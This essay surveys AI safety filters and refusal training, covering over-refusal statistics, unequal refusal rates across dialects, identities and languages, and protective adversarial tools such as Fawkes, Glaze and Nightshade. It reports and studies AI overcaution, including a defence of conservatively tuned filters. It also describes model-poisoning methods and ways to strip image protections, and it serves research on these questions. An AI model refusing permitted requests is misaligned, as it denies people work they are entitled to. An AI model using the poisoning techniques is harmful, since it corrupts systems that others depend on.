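Developers rely on filters and on training the language model to refuse certain requests. A filter is a separate model that reads the user's request, the answer or both, and blocks whatever it scores as too dangerous. To train refusals, developers commonly have people compare pairs of answers, then train a reward model to predict which answer those people would prefer. The language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly, including refusals.

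Developers can change a filter without retraining the model behind it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), for example, describes Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as one model with different safeguards.

Both kinds of safeguard can block a harmless request or allow a harmful one. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measure the two errors separately:

over-refusal rate = P(refusal | harmless request)

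harmful-compliance rate = P(unsafe answer | harmful request)

In one recorded over-refusal, a user asked Llama 2, an older model from Meta, how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a running program. The model replied that it could not help with harming any living being.

Al Hasan and Biswas tested 21 models that anyone can download, using English prompts, and had another language model classify the answers. These are some of their results on OR-Bench, which consists mostly of harmless requests that sound dangerous:

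| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

Airavata, an Indian model, refused four in ten harmless requests and still answered more than one in ten harmful ones. Across all the models, the correlation between the two error rates was −0.03. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.46 to 0.41, so this is weak evidence that the errors are unrelated. But the table does show that a model can have low rates of both errors or high rates of both.

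### Filters that mistook dialect for abuse

Before chatbots, websites used toxicity classifiers to find abusive posts. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) reviews their failures. In 2019 Sap and colleagues found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in African American English. The bias came partly from the people who labelled the training data, who were less likely to call a tweet offensive when researchers told them its likely dialect.

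Classifiers also learned to treat the names of some groups as signs of abuse, because abusive posts often mention those groups, as Dixon and colleagues showed in 2018. In 2021, Dias Oliva and colleagues found that a popular toxicity-scoring service, which could not tell friendly insults from hostile ones, rated many prominent American drag queens' accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

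The problem carried over to language models. Albert Xu and colleagues found in 2021 that methods for removing toxic output also made models worse at continuing text that was written in African American English or mentioned minority groups.

Newer filters are themselves language models and can take more account of context, but they still flag harmless uses of slurs. In a 2021 test, four classifiers correctly passed only about 18% to 40% of harmless sentences containing a slur that its targets had reclaimed, although they handled ordinary swearing almost perfectly. Sabadin and colleagues found that a small filter model from 2025 still flagged 52% of reclaimed slurs.

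Dialect also affects training. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models predicted people's preferences about 4% less accurately for texts in African American Language than for matching texts in mainstream English, and often scored the African American Language versions lower. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites research showing that the filters developers use to clean training data remove a disproportionate share of this dialect. It made up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in the large collections examined. A chatbot could therefore serve speakers of the dialect worse even if it had no safety filter.

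### Who asks, whom the request is about and who gets hurt

Suppose a fraudster in London asks a chatbot to write a letter in Hausa, a West African language, that imitates a bank. The fraudster makes the request and the bank is its subject, but the letter would endanger the bank's Hausa-speaking customers. If the chatbot refuses to answer a genuine customer's question about such letters, the person asking loses out instead.

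Research on unequal safeguards covers groups in several roles, including the people a request is about and the people who make it, and a result about one role may not hold for another. A model that reliably refuses to insult Muslims could also refuse more of the harmless questions Muslims ask. Some studies vary other groups, such as the people a model is supposed to speak for or the people in a photograph.

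### Requests to attack a group

Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, studied how language models respond to toxic requests that target different groups. They inserted each of 41 groups into 800 request templates, such as a dialogue in which an employer denies jobs to members of some group. They submitted the resulting 32,800 prompts, all of which a safe model would have refused, to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B.

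The models refused most often when the target was Mexican, transgender, Jewish or Muslim. They refused less often when the target was American, Canadian, French, Taoist or heterosexual, or was described only as "men" or "women". Refusal patterns differed significantly between groups in every comparison except gender in GPT-4o.

With this many prompts, even a small difference can be statistically significant. Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 to 1, is a better guide to the size of a difference. Gender bias was substantial in Llama (V = 0.33) but almost absent in GPT-4o (V = 0.04), where V for nationality was 0.17. These values are calculated from the study's test statistics and assume 800 answers per group.

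The pattern mostly favours groups that have long faced discrimination, roughly the reverse of how older toxicity classifiers treated posts by members of those groups. A developer could defend it by arguing that a hateful article about transgender people is likely to do more damage than the same article about men. But Khorramrouz and Levy did not measure how harmful the answers were, so the study can't show that models gave more protection where it was more needed. For example, Christians were among the least protected religious groups, though they are a persecuted minority in some countries.

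Al Hasan and Biswas also compared targets and concluded that models protect disabled people less well than racial and religious groups, but their figures clearly support this for only one model, Airavata. It gave unsafe answers to 9.0% of toxic prompts about people with mental disabilities, compared with 2.6% to 5.7% for the other groups. DeepSeek-R1-7B gave unsafe answers least often to prompts about people with mental disabilities (0.05%) and most often to prompts about Jewish people (0.59%). Two Middle Eastern models, Jais and Silma, protected women least.

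Rates in most of the other models were below 1% for every group, and differences that small depend heavily on which model classifies the answers. One language model classified 0.11% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers to the toxic prompts as unsafe, and another classified 1.12%. The audit is good evidence that some small models protect people unequally, but not that disabled people fare worst in general. It also counted unsafe answers rather than refusals, and a model can answer a toxic prompt safely by correcting it.

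### Harmless requests that mention a group

The two judges agreed much more closely on over-refusal. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latino people, compared with 8.6% of prompts overall. In one case, someone wrote about loving their people and being proud to be Jewish, and Llama-3-8B refused, replying that it could not produce anything discriminatory.

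A model that treats the word "Jewish" as a warning sign might refuse a Jewish user's harmless message as well as an antisemitic request. If so, the tendency that protects Jewish people from strangers also makes the model less useful to them. Removing it without teaching the model to recognise antisemitism in some other way could leave them less protected.

### Telling a model who you are

Haq and Saldías kept the request the same and varied the cues about who was asking. They gave Gemma 3 12B and Qwen-3-VL-8B the openings of 2,219 Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence continuation of each. In some versions, a short biography introduced the user as a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. Other versions had no biography and gave the instruction in standard English, African American Vernacular English or Singlish,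 the everyday English of Singapore.

Qwen never refused. Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse when given the Black biography than the White one, and 1.8 points less likely when given the Singaporean one. Haq and Saldías also describe the effect of stating a Black identity as a 400% increase in the odds of refusal, which makes it seem much larger than the change in percentage points does.

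Nearly all of these were "soft" refusals, in which the model failed to do the task without saying that it would not, for example by asking for the full prompt. Of 1,743 refusals, only 38 were explicit, and the White biography received 15 of those, more than any other version. The soft refusals were distributed as follows:

| How the user came across | Soft refusals | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
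| Black biography | 630 | 28% |
| White and Singaporean biographies combined | 848 | 19% |
| African American Vernacular English, no biography | 116 | 5% |
| Standard English, no biography | 95 | 4% |
| Singlish, no biography | 16 | 1% |

Adding any biography made more difference than changing the race in it. The Black and White biographies differed by a single word, so the comparison between them is still fair, and it shows a real disadvantage for the Black user. But many of the soft refusals may reflect confusion about the task more than caution about race.

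The paper emphasises that dialect reduced refusals almost to zero, which is true only in comparison with the biographies. Compared with standard English and no biography, African American Vernacular English led to slightly more soft refusals, and only Singlish led to fewer. The biographies were also in the model's background instructions, while the dialect was in the request, and this difference in placement could explain some of the gap in refusals.

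Haq and Saldías found that answers to dialect prompts were slightly more negative in tone than answers to standard English. They worry that dialect speakers may receive less protection from hostile content, but the difference was no more than 0.016 on a scale where 1 would be a very large change. They wrote only one instruction of each prompt in dialect, with help from a language model, and left the rest in standard English. Real speakers would write the whole message in their own way and might get different results.

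Other studies have found larger gaps in a single small model, Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta released in 2024. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) gave the model political questions along with biographies of imaginary users. The model refused 43% of the time when the user was Indigenous and 25% to 31% of the time for users of every other race. On questions about Gaza, it refused Indigenous users 72% of the time. A developer may have good reasons to keep a chatbot out of political arguments, but those reasons don't explain why it should refuse Indigenous users more often than others.

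*Behavioral Coherence* (2025) had the same model play 627 invented people answering a questionnaire about stigma. The model refused to answer in at least one of three runs for 61% of those who had not finished high school, compared with 4% of those with some college education. The gap may have more to do with age than education. The model also refused for 60% of those aged 15 to 18, most of whom would still be at school, and it may have been avoiding a sensitive subject with minors.

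### How much depends on the model

*No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested how identity affects refusals by asking 16 models how a particular kind of person, such as a Muslim or a transgender woman, would classify a text. The models had to imagine the views of this person, who was neither the user nor the target of an attack. On average, the models refused 14.7% of the time for a Black person, 12.3% for a White person, 8.4% for a transgender woman and 4.3% for a man. The high figure for White people suggests that many models were reacting to any mention of race.

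The choice of model affected refusals more than the identity did. When asked to judge whether a text was offensive, Llama 2 13B refused 87% of the time and the newer Llama 3.2 3B only 0.1%. Refusals rose, however, from 0.2% in Google's Gemma 7B to 13% in the newer Gemma 2 9B. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues concluded that earlier research had overestimated the effect of identity, partly because its results depended on which models and tasks it used.

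Results with photographs are similar. *VISTA* (2026) tested six models that can describe images. Qwen2-VL refused 51% of requests about Asian people and 35% of those about Black people, while four of the other models, including GPT-4o-mini, refused at most 2.2% for any group.

Large gaps therefore seem to be a fault of particular models, many of them old. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro date from 2024, and their developers have since replaced them several times. But a company that builds a cheap chatbot on an old open model such as Llama 3.1 8B also inherits that model's refusals.

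### Weaker protection in other languages

Gaps between languages are often larger than gaps between groups who write in English. Sabadin and colleagues tested filters in 11 languages on two kinds of sentence, which native speakers had written or checked. One kind was hateful but contained no slurs or swearing. The other was harmless but resembled hate speech, such as a post that quotes an insult in order to condemn it. These are the results for two filter models from 2025 in five of the languages:

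| Language | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| Spanish | 31% | 9% | 64% | 4% |
| Mandarin | 23% | 24% | 61% | 6% |
| Arabic | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

Both filters had their lowest rate of false alarms in Hindi but also missed more hate in Hindi than in any other language, so an auditor who counted only false alarms would wrongly conclude that Hindi speakers were the best treated. PolyGuard flagged more harmless sentences in Arabic than in any other language, and missed more hate in Arabic than in any language except Hindi.

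Some gap between a filter's best and worst languages will appear by chance. If its true error rate were 10% in each of ten languages and researchers tested 100 sentences in each, they should expect a gap of about nine percentage points. Sabadin and colleagues allowed for this and found that Qwen3Guard 8B's gap in missed hate between English and Hindi was 69 points, while chance alone would produce about 24.

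Larger models still performed poorly in Arabic and Hindi. Sabadin and colleagues measured the probability that a filter scores a hateful sentence higher than a harmless one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Between a small version of Qwen3Guard and a larger one, the average for the other nine languages rose from 0.65 to 0.81, but Arabic rose only from 0.55 to 0.59 and Hindi stayed at 0.54.

All three researchers have ties to a company that sells a different approach to moderation, which gives them an interest in showing that existing filters fail. They also used the filters for something other than their intended task of judging requests to a chatbot. Still, the failures are not inevitable, since a simpler toxicity classifier missed only 19% of the hateful Hindi sentences. However, it also flagged 58% of the harmless ones.

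Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2023 Amnesty International report that found Meta's moderation systems had failed to respond properly to posts targeting Tigrayans during the war in northern Ethiopia, while its algorithms spread the posts further. Such posts could harm even Tigrayans who did not use the platform.

Arabic and Hindi have hundreds of millions of speakers and plenty of text online. Trained refusal may be even weaker in languages with less online text. *LSR* (2026), a set of safety tests for West African languages, cites earlier research in which preference training cut harmful output by about 45% in well-resourced languages but only 20% in others. It also notes that organisations in Nigeria and Ghana already use leading models for health, legal and government work, without safety tests in the languages those services use.

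*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examined the pattern of internal activity that accompanies models' refusals in English. When harmful prompts were in Twi, Hausa, Amharic or Swahili, less than 10% of that pattern remained in most combinations of language and model. The models seemed to represent the meaning of the prompts without connecting it to refusal. This result doesn't show how often the models would have given a harmful answer, because it measures only internal activity.

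*IndicSafe* (2026) tested models in 12 South Asian languages, which together have more than 1.2 billion speakers, and reports that safety judgements agreed across languages for only 12.8% of prompts. Some models refused too much and others missed harmful content. The 12.8% figure may make the judgements seem less consistent than they were. If it counts only prompts that got the same judgement in all 12 languages, and errors were independent, the models could have given the usual judgement about 84% of the time in each language.

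The evidence is mixed. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that models usually complied with fewer harmful requests in other languages than in English. The models may have been safer in those languages, or too poor at them to produce what the user wanted. Further training on harmless text often made the models comply with more harmful requests, sometimes in English as well. A local company that adapts a model to its customers' language could therefore weaken the safeguards without meaning to.

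### Is some over-refusal a fair price?

Developers accept some over-refusal because they think answering a harmful request is usually worse than refusing a harmless one. Let p be the chance that a request is harmful, H the damage from answering if it is, and B the loss from refusing if it isn't. Refusing does less harm on average when

pH > (1 − p)B

If answering a harmful request does 1,000 times as much harm as answering a harmless one does good, the model should refuse any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful, even though nearly everyone it refuses near that threshold will be innocent. If the harm is only ten times the benefit, the threshold rises to about 9%. This reasoning supports caution with questions about dangerous pathogens, but it does little to justify refusing someone who says they are proud to be Jewish.

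When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that it had tuned the model's filters conservatively and that they sometimes caught harmless requests. The filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. The commentary *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card* defends the conservative tuning. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the commentary argues that Anthropic would not have released Fable at all without the filters, so a user who gets Opus 5% of the time would have had it all the time.

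The argument works well for a typical user, but refusals are not evenly spread. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in one outside test and nearly all the biology and cybersecurity questions in another. The model's filters therefore block biologists and security professionals much more often than the average suggests.

It is also unclear how much over-refusal is necessary for safety. In the audit by Al Hasan and Biswas, Llama-3-8B refused 11.1% of the harmless requests in OR-Bench and answered 0.3% of harmful requests unsafely. Llama-3.1-8B refused only 3.7% of the harmless requests and answered 0.5% of the harmful ones unsafely, so some of the earlier over-refusal was evidently unnecessary. Llama 3.3 70B refused only 0.3% of the harmless requests but answered 4.4% of the harmful ones unsafely, so some of the earlier over-refusal may have been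 needed for safety.

Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than its predecessor in one set of cybersecurity tests, but also refuses more harmless ones. The company reports that Claude Opus 5 has strong results on harmful requests and one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

Refusal rates for harmless requests are now far below those in most studies of unequal treatment. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety* reports that Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of harmless requests, up from 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and handled 99.78% of harmful requests safely. A model that refuses so few harmless requests can't refuse many people in any large group, at least on requests like those in the test.

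But an overall rate of 0.23% could include a rate of 5% for a subject that makes up 4% of requests. Sabadin and colleagues want developers to publish both kinds of error for each language and dialect. That would take a lot of testing because errors are rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between refusal rates of 0.23% and 0.46% in two groups, a developer would need roughly 10,000 harmless test requests for each group.

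## Whether tools made from attacks protect the people who use them

Sabadin and colleagues want developers to publish error rates for each dialect, which depends on the developers agreeing. Other researchers have built tools for people who can't get a developer to change anything. These protective attacks use the same techniques as adversarial examples and poisoning, but their users are subjects of the system, such as people whose photographs a face-recognition company has collected.

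### Changing a system from outside

Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues (2018) make the general case for such tools in *POTs*. They argue that most work on algorithmic fairness assumes the company running a system is willing to fix it, though the company may have no reason to and may not know what people outside it need. Those people know how the system harms them, and they often supply some of its inputs. "Protective optimization technologies", or POTs, help them change those inputs so that the system does less harm. The paper also counts some tricks that people already use, such as Uber drivers switching off the app together and then turning it back on to trigger higher fares.

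In simplified form, the people affected choose altered inputs, x′, that

keep C(x → x′) low and make B(θ*) high, where θ* is the θ that maximises U(x′, θ)

Here x stands for the inputs the company would otherwise have received, C for the cost of changing them, U for the company's gain, θ for the settings of its system, and B for the benefit to the people affected. The company still chooses the settings that suit it best. The aim is to change its inputs so that the settings it chooses are also better for those people.

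In one example, Kulynych and colleagues consider a bank that trains a model on past loans to predict who will repay. The model wrongly turns down some applicants who have little money in their accounts. Volunteers therefore take out and repay loans chosen to shift the model in those applicants' favour when the bank retrains it. This is poisoning, although the loans and repayments are real. They simulated the plan with 1,000 German loan records. Adding ten well-chosen loans to the 800 on which the bank's model trained cut the number of wrongly refused applicants in the target group by nine. The reduction was seven when other people's new loans reached the bank at the same time.

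The poisoned model also approved more people who would not repay, and their number rose sharply once the volunteers added a seventh loan. The bank would lose money, and some of the new borrowers might be worse off too, since Kulynych and colleagues acknowledge that expensive credit can leave poor people poorer in the long run. The volunteers would also need enough money to repay their loans, and data similar to the bank's.

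In the researchers' other case, the navigation app Waze was sending motorway traffic through Leonia, New Jersey. They calculated which streets the town should slow down to make the detour unattractive. If Leonia could make journeys along those streets take up to 75% longer, Waze would keep drivers on the motorway until traffic there slowed to 19 miles an hour, rather than diverting them at 31. But the drivers would probably go through another town instead, and Leonia's own residents would take longer to get around.

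Kulynych and colleagues also warn that the people with the most knowledge and money are likely to build the most effective tools of this kind, which could leave the least powerful no better off. Free software is one answer, and several of the best-known free tools from adversarial machine learning protect photographs and art. In a study of impact statements, Albert, Kulynych and colleagues call adversarial machine learning "a natural toolbox" for contesting such systems.

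### How Fawkes alters a photograph

Fawkes is a free program from the University of Chicago that alters people's photographs before they post them. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (*Fawkes*, 2020) designed it for use against companies such as Clearview AI. Friends should still recognise the person in the altered photographs, but a model that a company trains on them should fail to recognise that person in an ordinary picture, such as one from a street camera.

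A face-recognition model contains a feature extractor, written Φ, which turns each picture into a list of numbers. Pictures of the same person produce similar lists. Fawkes uses an extractor of its own and works in three steps:

1. It compares the user's photographs with public pictures of other people and chooses somebody whose numbers are very different.
2. It pairs each of the user's photographs, x, with a picture of that other person, x_T.
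3. It searches for a change, δ, that moves the photograph's numbers as close as possible to the other person's:

minimise distance(Φ(x + δ), Φ(x_T)), subject to visible change < ρ

The perturbation budget ρ limits how different two pictures are estimated to look to a human viewer, rather than how much each pixel changes.

Suppose the lists of numbers are positions on a map. Alice's real face belongs in the south-east, and Fawkes moves her posted photographs to the north-west. A model trained on those photographs attaches her name to the north-west. When a street camera photographs her, the picture lands in the south-east, where the nearest name belongs to someone else. Fawkes therefore depends on another person's name being near Alice's real position. In one test it protected the user 68% of the time when the model had names for only two people, and more than 99% of the time when it had names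 for more than six. Fawkes can also harm a third party, because the system may identify Alice as that person.

Shan and colleagues reported that Fawkes worked at least 95% of the time however the company trained its model. They also tested commercial services from Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese company Face++, but only with 82 photographs of one of the researchers. They altered and uploaded 50, then checked whether each service recognised the other 32. The basic version of Fawkes prevented recognition every time at Microsoft, 34% of the time at Amazon and never at Face++. A stronger version succeeded every time at all three. The team made it by adversarially training Fawkes's own feature extractor, so a technique for defending models made an attack on them more effective.

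Protection fell below 39% when more than 15% of a user's photographs in the training data were unaltered, and few people can control what their friends, employers or local newspapers post. Shan and colleagues suggested opening a second account under another identity and filling it with pictures altered so that the model computes numbers for them similar to those for the user's real face. This kept protection above 87% as long as less than 31% of the user's photographs were unaltered, but running a second account is a lot to ask of someone who only wants to share holiday pictures.

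They also expected Fawkes to work less well against police forces and other agencies with lawful access to photographs. People can't run Fawkes on a picture a border officer took of them, so it would offer little protection against an app such as Mobile Fortify, which searches government records.

### Glaze and Nightshade

Artists have a similar problem with image generators. Someone can download about 20 of an artist's pictures, train a public generator on them in less than 20 minutes, and produce new pictures in the artist's style. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) tested Fawkes against this in *Glaze* and found that it performed poorly. A face recogniser's features mostly describe identity, but a generator's features describe everything in a picture, including its objects, colours and layout. Fawkes spread its small change over all of these features, so the ones that describe style barely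 changed.

Glaze, from the same laboratory, concentrates the change on style. It first makes a temporary copy of the artwork in a very different style, such as Van Gogh's, with the same subject and layout. It then looks for a small change to the original that satisfies

minimise distance(Φ(x + δ), Φ(Ω(x, T))), subject to visible change < p

where Ω(x, T) is the copy in style T. The original and the copy differ mainly in style, so most of the change goes into style. A generator trained on the altered pictures then produces a blend of the two styles, which is often incoherent.

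The team surveyed 1,156 people from the art community, most of them professionals. Participants compared an artist's real work with imitations and judged whether Glaze had protected the style. At the normal setting, they judged the protection successful in about 93% of ratings, compared with less than 5% for imitations of unprotected work. The figure was still 87% when the artist had protected only a quarter of the pictures used for training, so Glaze seemed to work much better than Fawkes when some pictures were unprotected. More than 92% of participants said they would post the altered pictures on their own websites.

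Artists were a sensible choice to judge whether an imitation captured a style, but they may be stricter than the customers they could lose. Several said they could tell AI imitations from originals on close inspection but doubted that the public would. An imitation that an artist rejected might still be good enough for a customer who wants a cheap book cover.

Nightshade is aimed at the companies that train image generators. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) showed in *Nightshade* that someone could poison a model with far fewer pictures than researchers had assumed. A generator may train on hundreds of millions of captioned images, but only a tiny share of them concern any one subject. In one widely used collection of 600 million, the word "dragon" appeared in about 0.05% of captions. Someone who wants to corrupt the way a model draws dragons therefore has to outweigh only the training pictures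 of dragons and closely related subjects.

A poisoned picture of a dog still looks like a dog and has an accurate caption, but the features a model computes from it resemble those of a cat. A model that trains on enough such pictures will draw cats when a user asks for dogs. In the team's tests, fewer than 100 poisoned pictures were enough to control what SDXL, a leading open model at the time, drew for a chosen subject. The damage also spread to related subjects, so poisoning "fantasy art" affected pictures of dragons too. When the team attacked 250 subjects at once, the model could no longer produce meaningful images of anything.

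Nightshade's makers intended it to deter companies from ignoring artists' requests not to train on their work, though it doesn't stop anyone from copying a particular picture. They argued that it would be useful even if companies learned to detect it, since a company that discarded every poisoned picture would be doing what the artist had asked. If a company trained on the pictures anyway, the damage would affect everyone who used the model, including people who had never copied an artist.

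### Posted pictures stay the same while models improve

Fawkes was one of the tools that led Radiya-Dixit and colleagues to conclude that only laws could help. They described the contest as a game played in rounds, where both sides can change their methods but the user can't change pictures from earlier rounds. A model trained on pictures of someone at 20 can still recognise them at 30, so an alteration may have to work against every new model for a decade. If each year brought a 30% chance of a model that could defeat the alteration, it would have a 17% chance of lasting five years and 3% of lasting ten.

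Fawkes's protection lasted less than a year. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested it on pictures of 530 celebrities. The first public version, from July 2020, substantially raised the error rate of only one recogniser, the one its makers had designed it to defeat. An update in April 2021 worked against several more but failed against MagFace, released the month before. The update also didn't protect people who had already used the first version. When half of a person's pictures had the old protection and half had the new, a recogniser that the update normally defeated made errors only 6% of the time. LowKey, a rival tool, did better but failed against a recogniser adapted from CLIP, a general image model from OpenAI.

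A company can use the free tools too and study what they do, so it doesn't have to wait for better models. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues trained a recogniser to cope with both tools. An ordinary recogniser had failed on protected users 55% to 77% of the time, but the new one's error rate for them was no higher than for anyone else. They also built a detector that found 99.8% of altered pictures and was almost never wrong when it flagged one. They warned that police might single out people who had tried to hide. They acknowledged that testing on tidy pictures of celebrities, with only one protected person at a time, may have made the company's task easier.

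The Glaze team tested its own tool against a similar method and reported that raters still judged the protection successful at least 88% of the time. It argued that even a weakened alteration can protect art, because it can leave visible flaws in the picture a generator produces, and an imitation has to look good to be worth anything. A recogniser, by contrast, gives either the right name or the wrong one, so weakening the alteration slightly may be enough to restore the right name.

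That argument was reasonable, but it didn't hold up for long. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2024) reported its own user study and found that people could bypass all the existing protections against style copying with little effort and ready-made software. The Glaze team had tested several countermeasures, including some that outsiders had tried after Glaze's release, but a copier is free to try others. The title of *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) suggests that even less skill was needed by then.

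In 2025, another group of researchers published LightShed, a method that can detect Nightshade's changes and remove them. Removal is worse for artists than detection alone, because a company could clean the pictures and train on them. If a company could only detect the changes, it might discard the pictures, and the makers' argument would still hold.

The makers of these tools warned that the protection might not last. The Fawkes paper says its authors were "under no illusion" that the tool was future-proof. The Glaze team repeated the warning on its website, on social media and in emails to artists, and described Glaze as a stopgap until laws took effect. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also want laws, so the disagreement is mainly about what people should do in the meantime. The warnings may also have reached fewer people than the claims of protection did. Fawkes, which was promoted as offering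 "strong protection", had 500,000 downloads by April 2021. Glaze had 740,000 by June 2023, and Nightshade had 250,000 in its first five days.

Newer tools are easier to use, but a company that has collected the protected pictures can still wait for a better model. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026) describes FaceCloak, which needs only one photograph to compute a change that the user can apply to all their others. Its makers report that it protects better than earlier tools and survives common kinds of image processing. Reusing one change may also make it easier to detect and remove. The Fawkes team gave every photograph a different change to reduce that risk.

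### Hats, glasses and T-shirts tested on a handful of people

Other tools are worn instead of applied to photographs. Researchers have printed patterns on T-shirts, patches, caps and spectacle frames to stop software from recognising the wearer, or from detecting a person at all. In principle, the wearer can respond to the deployer's defence, which someone posting photographs cannot do.

But the wearer can respond only if they know what the deployer has chosen. The Fawkes paper objects that such accessories are conspicuous and need full access to the model they are meant to fool, so they stop working when the deployer updates it. A marcher can't inspect the police's model beforehand. If the police keep the footage, they can search it again years later with a better model, and the marcher has the same problem as someone who posted an altered photograph.

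Albert, Delano and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Testing in the Real World*, examined how seven papers had tested such items on people. They concentrated on work that had attracted press coverage, so the seven may not be typical of the field. The table adds a calculation to their findings. Even if an item had worked for everyone who tried it, the true failure rate could still be as high as the last column shows, at 95% confidence:

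| Item | People tested | Details reported about them | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Unknown | None | Unknown |
| Cap | 1 | None | 95% |
| Cap | 10 | Age, gender | 26% |
| T-shirt | 5 | Gender | 45% |
| T-shirt | 1 | None | 95% |
| Spectacles | 3 | Age, gender, race | 63% |
| Spectacles | 5 | None | 45% |

The six papers with known samples tested 25 people in total. The calculation is also generous because it treats them as a random sample of future wearers, when many were the researchers or their friends and colleagues. Tests of clothing rarely varied the wearer's height or weight, although a printed pattern stretches differently on different bodies. Some of the items might work differently on different skin, but only one paper reported its participants' race.

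Most of the evidence in this field comes from digitally adding the pattern to existing images. Two of the papers noted that results on a screen can differ from results in a room. The press still described some items as though they were ready to wear. Researchers had tested the "Invisibility Cloak", which the New Yorker covered at length, and the "Invisible Mask" on one person each.

None of the seven papers discussed consent procedures or ethics board approval. Only one, which used a cap that shone infrared light at the wearer's face, discussed possible harm to participants. Its authors said they had limited the number of volunteers because of the medical risk.

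Several of the auditors said advocates had nonetheless approached them about using such techniques in "high risk, real world contexts". They did not describe the cases, but a failure could mean prison for a dissident in an authoritarian country. Albert and colleagues want researchers to test them on more people, especially those whom surveillance affects most, such as Black people, transgender people and sex workers. They admit that this could harm participants if the researchers are inexperienced, and that a more reliable disguise would also help people evading the police for other reasons.

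### Recent trials ask whether people like the pictures

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have involved more people, but mostly to judge images. *AuraMask* (2026) describes filters meant to make protected photographs attractive and reports two online studies with 315 participants each. Each participant saw one photograph beside its protected version and answered a questionnaire about the pair. The studies covered seven protection methods, so each study had about 45 people per method if the groups were equal. The first study included blurred, dark and non-human faces, so the team repeated it with five clear portraits. All the pictures came from a public collection, and participants might be fussier about their own faces.

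*Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) asked people which kind of protection they would use. Nobody chose the existing methods that replace a face with a synthetic one, because the result no longer looked like the right person. Some chose Fawkes, but only those who could put up with visible noise, even though Fawkes's makers had described its changes as imperceptible. Most preferred the researchers' own method, PerceptFace, which alters the face subtly. Someone who finds Fawkes's noise ugly may leave a few favourite pictures unprotected, and Radiya-Dixit and colleagues found that a single unprotected picture could greatly weaken the protection of all the others.

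The 2026 paper on off-the-shelf models also used 21 human judges to compare the quality of images. The sample is small, but image quality matters in practice because stripping the protection from a picture is of little use to a copier if it ruins the picture. These trials help to show whether people would use a tool and whether a copier would be satisfied with the result. They don't measure how often a camera would recognise the people using the tool, which a protester would need to know.

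### When weak protection is better than none

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues argue that a weak tool can leave people worse off, because someone who would never have posted a photograph might do so in the belief that it was safe. Suppose someone would take a risk, such as attending a march, a times without a tool and b times with it, and the tool really works in a share s of cases. The tool reduces the number of times they are exposed only if

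b(1 − s) < a

For someone who would attend every march anyway, b equals a, so a tool that works even occasionally makes them safer, provided it doesn't draw attention to them. Someone who would attend two marches in ten without the tool, and all ten with it, needs it to work more than 80% of the time to be safer. They might reasonably think the extra marches are worth the danger, but they can't make that decision without a fair idea of s, and a test on one or five people doesn't provide it.

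None of these studies measured how many people take more risks because they trust a tool. The Glaze survey suggests some artists might. More than 95% of the artists posted their work online, and 53% of those had cut back or expected to because of AI. A tool that persuaded them to keep posting would give copiers more material. But over half of the artists who were cutting back thought posting less would seriously harm their careers, so many had a strong reason to post whether or not the tool worked. For them, a tool that stops only the laziest copiers is still worth a few minutes of computing time.

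Temporary protection also suits art better than faces. In the same survey, 81% of artists said their style had changed during their careers, and half of those were less worried about the theft of their old styles. If Glaze protects a picture for two years, that may cover much of the time when copying would hurt the artist most. A face changes much more slowly, and a photograph that identifies someone at a protest may still endanger them ten years later.

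The consequences of failure also differ. An artist whose protection fails may lose commissions, which can be serious, but can also stop posting new work. A dissident whom the police identify may have no second chance. A cap tested on one researcher could leave the dissident worse off than no cap if they wore it instead of an ordinary mask, or relied on it to go out when they would otherwise have stayed at home.

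Kulynych and colleagues see some value even in a tool that a company defeats, because the company's response shows how determined it is to keep control. That could help a campaign for a new law, but it would not help the people whose altered photographs the company already holds unless the law also made the company delete those photographs.

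## Who sets the threat model and who bears its costs

A company that trains its facial recognition system to work despite Fawkes pays for the training, but the people it can then identify bear the consequences. With most defences, the deployer similarly chooses the settings and bears some of the consequences, while users, subjects and third parties bear the rest. The size of the deployer's share affects how many innocent people a defence turns away, even when the deployer makes its calculations honestly.

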